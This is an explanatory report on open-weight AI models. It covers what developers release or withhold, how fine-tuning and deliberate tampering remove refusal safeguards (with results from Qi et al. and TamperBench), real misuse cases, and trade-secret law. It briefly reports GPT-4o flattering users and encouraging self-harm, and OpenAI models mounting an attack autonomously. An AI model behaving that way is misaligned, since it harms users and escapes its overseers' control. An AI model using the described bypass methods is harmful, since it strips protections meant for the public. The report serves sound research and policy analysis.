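# Repurposing of openly available AI models and the case for disclosure

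## What is released with an AI model and what can be held back

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers together with a program that runs it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Others put it on the internet, where anyone can download, run and change it. People then repurpose the model, using it in ways its original developer did not intend, and some of these uses are harmful. The developer of a downloadable model also knows things the file does not reveal, such as which texts the model learned from and how it behaved in safety tests. Repurposing might give the developer a stronger reason to publish this information or to withhold it, depending on what the information is and who would receive it.

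### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as multipliers. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The architecture is the plan of that calculation, which sets how many layers there are, how wide they are, and how they connect.

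Before training, the weights are random. The training program compares the model's prediction for the next token in a stretch of text with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records on AI models, estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

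Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of new examples, such as medical notes or conversations in a minority language. A fine-tuning set often holds thousands to millions of examples and may fit in less than a gigabyte (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*). The weights already encode grammar and many facts, so fine-tuning only has to change them slightly. A variant called low-rank adaptation uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers.

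Adapting an existing AI model can cost far less than developing one. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers used low-rank adaptation on Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The ratio between these figures is roughly a million to one, but they belong to different models, and Llama 2-Chat 70B was not a leading model by today's standard. If it cost a hundredth as much to train, the ratio would still be around ten thousand to one.

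A person who can download a model may still be unable to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Beyond Release* as the difference between release and access. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Running it on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $25,000 each. Fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, roughly eight times as much as loading the model in compressed form. Renting the machines avoids most of the upfront cost, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

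### Release, disclosure and the word "open"

Release, which lets other people use a model, is separate from disclosure, which gives them information about it. A developer can publish long test reports on a model that outsiders cannot use, or post a model's weights with hardly any explanation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven degrees of release. In the first, a company keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. In the second, people can use the model only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney. In the third, outside software can query the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Models released in any of these three ways are closed, because the developer keeps the weights.

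Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, and the report gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example. The customer sends in examples, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer can then use the adapted model without holding its weights. The developer can inspect the examples and later shut off the adapted model. This control has limits, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who used such a service to remove a closed model's safeguards.

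An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few demands on users. For a model, the closest equivalent to source code is the training code and training data together, and most developers of open-weight models publish neither. Meta releases its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, under a licence that restricts use. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, comes with weights, data and code, but with some limits on use. A fully open model comes with all three and without those limits.

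In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to classifying AI systems as either open or closed. They argue that a system has many components, and that each can be open to a different degree, with its own benefits and drawbacks. They criticize policy documents, including a long 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for looking almost only at the weights. The criticism is valid here because a developer that has published its weights must still decide which other components to release.

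### What the weights give away

Someone who holds only the weights can work out some of the remaining items and has no hope of others.

| Item | What it is | Can a holder of the weights recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Already in hand |
| Architecture | The plan of the calculation | Almost entirely |
| Training code | The program that set the weights | No |
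| Training data | The material the model learned from | Fragments and approximations |
| Data-filtering rules | What the developer took out of the data, and how | No, though tests may hint at gaps |
| Fine-tuning methods | The examples, rewards and settings of the later training | In part |
| Safety test results | What the developer tested and found | No, but the holder can run new tests |
| Usage and incident data | What people do with the model and what goes wrong | No |

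Releasing a model's weights reveals most of its architecture, because a weight file consists of labelled blocks of numbers whose sizes show most of the layout. A developer that wants people to run the model will also publish the code for running it, which specifies the architecture. The weights do not reveal the training code, because many different programs could have produced the same numbers.

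Whether developers can hold back training data is contested, because models memorise some of it and users can get them to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes evidence that some models, open and closed, have memorised very large amounts of copyrighted text, and that fine-tuning can make them output it. In one case, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that data can also be extracted from the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse requests. The researchers extracted significant amounts of this data from open models, then trained a base model (one that had not yet gone through those stages) on it and recovered a meaningful part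 of the original performance.

If a developer publishes the weights from both before and after fine-tuning, one can approximate the fine-tuning data without relying on memorised text. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, from the weights after, θ₁, gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. For any candidate text, one can compute the small step *u* that training on it would cause from θ₀. The product *u* · (θ₁ − θ₀) is large when that step points in the same direction. Morris and colleagues built a method that searches a public collection for texts whose combined steps best match θ₁ − θ₀.

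The method was tested on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic. A fresh copy of GPT-2, trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages that the method had picked and the fine-tuned model had labelled, sorted the news with 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for random passages and 88% for the actual fine-tuning data. The method did less well on film reviews, with 64% accuracy against 55% for random passages and 81% for the actual data. It therefore finds a usable substitute for the data rather than the data itself. It also requires knowing the training algorithm and the number of training steps, which a developer might withhold, and the largest model in the experiments had only 3 billion weights. *WARP* (2026) describes a related technique that estimates the proportions of different kinds of text used in fine-tuning, and reports results on the still smaller GPT-2-Small.

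Data-filtering rules are harder to infer from the weights. If a model knows little about a dangerous branch of virology, the developer may have filtered that material out, or the material may have been scarce to begin with, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

Access to the weights helps outsiders most with safety tests. They cannot reconstruct the developer's records or learn how earlier versions behaved, but they can test the finished model as thoroughly as their skill and hardware allow. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, and for many studies of how a model works inside. Closed models allow only limited and noisy evaluation from the text they return. Studying how training data shaped a model's behaviour often requires the data itself, or checkpoints,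 which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

A model's weights contain no usage data. A company that serves a closed model can log every request. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer see what people do with it or trace misuse back to its source. A developer that also runs the model as a paid service sees only the traffic on that service. The original developer therefore has no record it could disclose for most of the use of an open-weight model.

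### Why an open release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August. They counted more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken down its own page and published a corrected version, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies already on other people's machines.

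Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls, so replacing one file changes the model for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model can't replace the copies that other people hold. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can release a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Anyone who has the weights can also often remove the model's safeguards.

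A developer that holds back a model's weights can still release them later. Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot therefore had twelve days to watch how customers used the model, and could still have changed its mind about the release. Likewise, a developer can publish its filtering rules a year after the weights, but it cannot make them secret again once people have read them.

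### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed models, so what people do with them matters more than it would if they were years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

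These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. DeepSeek-R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. The measure also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the leading laboratories' internal models is larger by an unknown amount.

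The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests understate the gap for open-weight models.

A model's hacking skill is a better guide to its potential for misuse than a general score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that on the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI is less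 confident in the network result, which rests on fewer tests, and thinks its set-up slightly understates what open-weight models can do. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for a newer Z.ai model, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

### One release, item by item

For gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI could not have recalled, the list comes out as follows.

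- Weights: public, under a permissive licence. OpenAI published only the finished model, however, and kept the weights from before fine-tuning. The method of Morris and colleagues therefore has no θ₀ to start from.
- Architecture: public, along with code for running the model.
- Training code: withheld.
- Training data: withheld. OpenAI described it in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming.
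- Data-filtering rules: mostly withheld. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered out hazardous biological material, without publishing the filter. Casper and colleagues report that one study found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, while other teams have had success with it on other models. They add that such results are hard to compare because developers' documentation often omits how much data the filter removed.
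- Fine-tuning methods: public in outline only. OpenAI named the general technique and kept the examples and the reward settings.
- Safety test results: public in large part. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes itself and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts, reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. It did not release those versions.
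- Usage and incident data: Hugging Face publishes a download count. OpenAI has no view of what people do with the copies they run themselves.

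## How third parties repurpose released models

Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use them, so evidence about repurposing comes from outside researchers who alter models and measure the result, a charity that traces abuse imagery, and security companies that monitor criminal forums.

### Five things people do with a released model

The table separates five cases by what the downstream developer or user does.

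| Case | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted adaptation | Fine-tunes the model for a purpose the original developer welcomes, and the safeguards survive | A hospital trains a model on medical notes |
| Accidental weakening | Does the same, but the adapted model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original | A school's tutoring chatbot starts answering questions about writing malware |
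| Deliberate removal of safeguards | Alters the model so that it stops refusing | Someone posts an "uncensored" copy of a chatbot model |
| Training in a harmful skill | Teaches the model something harmful that it did badly or not at all | Someone trains an image model to put a real person's likeness into sexual images |
| Unaltered use in a new setting | Leaves the weights alone and uses the model for something its developer did not build it for | Fraudsters use a general chatbot model to write to their victims |

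Adaptation that the original developer wants is one of the main reasons for releasing weights, and it is not repurposing. Accidental weakening is a mixed case because the downstream developer has a purpose the original developer would approve of, but the adapted model will now also serve purposes that neither approves of.

Removing safeguards exposes only the capabilities a model already has. A model that learned little virology will still answer virology questions badly once it stops refusing them. Further training can also add skill. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an attempt to do this with gpt-oss in biology and hacking.

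Unforeseen uses can also be beneficial. In *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Shen (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), to contain an attack by OpenAI models acting autonomously.

### Where the cases run together

Suppose a security firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, so that they can fix the weaknesses it finds. The firm has removed safeguards and trained the model in a harmful skill, but its purpose is lawful and many developers would welcome it. If the firm later posts the weights online, anyone can use the same model to attack networks without their owners' consent. Whether a repurposed model is used legitimately or harmfully therefore depends on who has it and what they want to do with it, as well as on the weights.

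Hugging Face has to make this judgement without knowing what people who download a model plan to do with it. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the company applied this policy to altered versions of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in 2026. In early October the site took down a version whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another stripped version by the same creator. That version's title did not mention hacking, and users could download its files after accepting conditions. The company did not answer questions about the difference. If the two versions are about equally capable, users could still download a model with roughly the same capabilities as the one the site removed.

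People who make tools for removing refusals object to the assumption that a model without refusals is a weapon. One of them, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removal only turns a model into "an answering machine". He has a point about intent, since a novelist or a security researcher may also be tired of refusals, but the model will also answer people with worse motives.

GLM-5.3 blurs the boundary between intended use and repurposing because its original developer trained it in the dangerous skill. Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Defenders and attackers do much the same work until one repairs the flaw and the other exploits it. A criminal who runs the unaltered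 weights is therefore using a skill the developer deliberately trained, but for a purpose it did not intend.

Harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so someone who wants them weaker could choose such data on purpose. An inspector who saw only the data could not tell whether the weakening was deliberate or accidental.

### Four kinds of actor and one altered copy

The harm repurposing can do depends partly on how many people can alter a model. In a November 2026 framework developed jointly by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor.

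- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on ready-made software and on published tricks for getting around refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build larger systems around it, such as agents that carry out long tasks.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a company that develops models.

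Ordinary users far outnumber other users, and most of them could not remove a large model's safeguards themselves. But as Tse and colleagues explain, a professional team can do it once and post the altered model for everyone. Suppose altering a model takes resources *A*, including skill as well as money, and running it takes *r*. If *n* people each alter their own copy, they need *n*(*A* + *r*) in total. If one of them shares the altered copy, the total falls to *A* + *nr*, and each additional user needs only *r*. However large *A* is, it protects against misuse only until someone with the necessary skill and money shares an altered copy.

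The running cost *r* is a more lasting obstacle for the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the framework also recommends judging open-weight models more strictly than closed ones of the same ability, which would make releases like Z.ai's harder.

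Hosting can give people access to models too large for them to run themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, considers Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion weights. Nobody can run a model that size at home, but someone with a data centre could remove its safeguards and sell access from a country that does not object. The customer would need only an account. The article adds that people have removed safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and have demonstrated removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. It also notes that models can perform worse after their safeguards are removed.

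Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, says in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished product to everybody.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards

The best-known evidence for accidental weakening comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

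| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model has slightly different rates before fine-tuning because each collection came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept during testing.

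Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. New training may overwrite some of what the model learned in its safety training, as often happens when a network learns a second task. Or the two kinds of training may conflict, because a model that learns from thousands of examples to do as the user asks may become less likely to refuse. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

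Adding examples of refusals to the harmless data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after training on Alpaca from 31.8% to about 20%, still more than three times its rate before fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards but did not remove them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples instead raised the rates to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Both models are long out of date, and these percentages do not describe current ones. The practical problem remains, because a downstream developer has no reason to suspect that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original developer's safety work. Unless the company retests the model after changing it, it will not know that the safeguards are weaker.

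### How safeguards hold up against deliberate tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 newer open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds imitated accidents by fine-tuning on harmless data, and the other seven were malicious. Five of the models were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

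For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 different settings. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth of the original score. This limit excludes models that comply with harmful requests but know too little to be much use to a criminal. Without it, one attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

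The most effective attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The score is an average of ratings from StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model could average 0.74 by answering nearly all the requests somewhat vaguely, or by refusing some and answering the rest in detail, so the score is not the share of requests answered. A convincing answer can also be wrong, so a high score does not show that the answers would work.

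Among the models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defence, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some models already scored high before anyone tampered with them, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.64. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than malicious tampering, as in the 2023 results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds of tampering.

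The defences made little difference. The most effective of the five defended models had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version, but it was much less capable even before tampering, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, and none withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence, with its settings tuned for the purpose, cut Qwen3-8B's score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Stopping less determined attackers helps when people have to alter their own copies, but it helps much less once a persistent attacker has shared an altered copy.

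The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. The largest of the 21 had 8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. The researchers have begun testing larger models. Under one malicious attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and its 8-billion-weight relative 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its smaller relative 0.83. These results give no sign that size protects a model, at least up to 70 billion weights. The tests also covered only safeguards that make a model refuse requests. They do not show how well a model resists attack if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal.

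*Guardrails Under Test* reports a smaller, narrower experiment on whether models will help with terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran it, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Of all replies, 57% were full refusals, but two models that had been stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

Among models with their safeguards in place, however, being open or closed did not determine how safe a model was. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An open-weight model can therefore be released with safeguards as strong as a closed model's, but its developer cannot ensure that they stay in place.

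### Abuse imagery: harm on a large scale

The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds such material online and works to have it taken down. Its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos they saw.

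These counts are good evidence that the material exists but weaker evidence of how fast it is growing, because they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the IWF explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The total for 2025 was only 14% higher than for 2024, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). Since videos rose from 13 to 3,443, the number of still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,500. The IWF then found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

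Analysts can rarely prove which model produced a given image, because offenders can strip out the identifying data. The evidence linking these images to open-weight models therefore comes from what offenders say and share, and it doesn't show what percentage of the images those models produced. The IWF calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice", and Casper and colleagues likewise describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making this material. Some dark web forums ban users who try to make it with cloud services, because the company running the service might trace them. On one such forum, analysts found 202 altered models in December 2025, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims.

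The forums also show how one altered copy serves many people. Low-rank adaptation produces small files that run offline on an ordinary computer, and the IWF reports that some threads for sharing models drew tens of thousands of views. Not every view leads to a download, and one person can view a thread many times, but the audience is still far larger than the group of people who train the models.

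AI-generated images of abuse have real victims even when the scenes they show never happened. The IWF has found freely available models that offenders trained on images of a girl whose abuse ended years ago and who is now in her twenties. Each new image made with such a model further violates someone who has already been abused.

### Criminal chatbots and a military model

Sellers also market text models to criminals, but it is harder to tell what these products are built on. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus for sale on a hacking forum in September 2026, and that the service could generate malware.

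At least one such service, Kriminal.ai, runs on a closed model rather than an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The chatbot is sold openly to cybercriminals at five price levels, with payment in cryptocurrency. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found it was reselling access to Grok with the safeguards bypassed. The developer of a closed model can cut off such a service once it finds out about it.

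There is firmer evidence that people also build criminal tools on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work by Simonovich that identified versions fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Among the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative whose creators claimed it had written working ransomware in their tests. They were promoting their own model, and their claim doesn't identify any victim.

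In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, so the case shows a breach of Meta's terms but not whether any harm followed. Within days Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and contractors to use Llama, so whether a military adaptation counted as repurposing now depended on who made it.

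### Hacking, terrorism and biology: mostly possibility

Evidence on hacking with open-weight models comes largely from controlled tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading systems. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

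Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined the model's safeguards as well as its skill. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 also exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude deserves some caution. Irregular's results support their findings on GLM-5.3's skill, but not on its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can use the same capabilities.

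All these attacks took place in test environments. They show that someone with the weights could automate parts of an attack, but not how many people have done so. In a 2022 experiment, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules, which likewise showed that such misuse was possible but not how common it was.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. *Guardrails Under Test* gives these totals without separating open models from closed ones, so they do not show what part open-weight models played. They also do not show how many of the attackers would have managed without AI.

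Sceptics hold that AI makes terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that preference, because it is cheap and simple and no company monitors its use. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it is not evidence that they already have. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) likewise treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack enabled by AI as a future event, and offers nine predictions about how it might happen.

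In biology, the case that drew attention in 2026 involved Claude, a closed model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), it emerged in September that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. This is worrying but falls well short of an attack.

It also illustrates a bias in the record of known cases. Anthropic was in a position to notice this use, but an open-weight model's developer would not have been if the same person had asked the same questions of that model at home. Abuse imagery made with open-weight models still comes to light because offenders circulate the images and analysts find them. A question about a pathogen leaves nothing similar for analysts to find, so a lack of known biological cases involving open-weight models is only weak evidence that there have been none.

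## Proprietary information and what secrecy still protects

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep secret how it made them, and most do. Companies usually call this information proprietary, which means only that they keep it to themselves for commercial advantage. Some of it is also a trade secret, which gives a company legal rights against people who steal it and, in the United States, an argument against a government order to publish it.

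### What makes information a trade secret

In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws protect information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. Competitors must not generally know the information or be able to work it out easily by proper means. It must have economic value because they do not know it. And the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets nearly the same conditions.

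A collection can qualify as a trade secret under either law even if every part of it is public. A developer might assemble its training data entirely from public web pages and still have a trade secret in its choice of pages and their proportions.

Trade-secret law prohibits theft and breaches of confidence, but it allows a rival to discover the same thing independently or to study a product it has lawfully obtained. The EU directive expressly allows people to take apart and test a product that has been made available to the public, as open weights have been. A company that used the method of Morris and colleagues to approximate the fine-tuning data behind a released model would therefore have a good defence against a trade-secret claim, although the model's licence might forbid the practice.

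A company that suspects theft still has to prove misconduct. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the case in June for the second time, ruling that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

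Publishing a model's weights ends their trade secret protection. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality loses the property right in it. People who download open weights have no such duty. Meta's Llama licence restricts what they may do with the model but lets them pass the weights on.

### What an open-weight developer can still keep secret

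The table applies these conditions to the items a developer might hold back, assuming that it guards whatever it has not published.

| Item | Can it be a trade secret once the weights are public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Anyone can download them |
| Architecture | Mostly no | The weight file and the code for running it show the design |
| Training code | Yes | The weights do not reveal it |
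| Training data | Yes, especially the selection and proportions | Outsiders can extract fragments but not the whole collection |
| Data-filtering rules | Yes | Outsiders can test for gaps in the model's knowledge but cannot read off the rules |
| Fine-tuning methods | In part | Outsiders can recover some examples, but not the settings or the failed attempts |
| Safety test results | Doubtful | Outsiders can run their own tests, and rivals gain little from the developer's |
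| Usage and incident data | Yes, for the developer's own service | Only the developer has the logs |

Safety test results are the hardest item to fit into the definition. American law protects information for the value that somebody else could get by using or disclosing it, not because a bad result could embarrass the company or drive away customers. A developer has a better claim to the test questions, which lose their value once other companies train models to answer them.

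For a closed model, all eight items can be trade secrets. Releasing the weights ends that status for the weights and most of the architecture, but the legal status of the other six changes little.

### How much developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of what developers publish. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) The researchers scored each company on 100 questions, called indicators, giving one point for each that it answered publicly in enough detail. Publishing a model's weights earns only one of these points. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

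The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and scored several companies for the first time. But seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI no longer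 named the company that supplied its computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website.

The table shows each company's total and its results on two groups of indicators about training data. "Data acquisition" covers how the company obtained the data. "Data properties" covers the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can see or reconstruct it.

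| Company | Weights of its main model | Total out of 100 | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 17% | 20% |
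| Meta | Open | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 17% | 20% |
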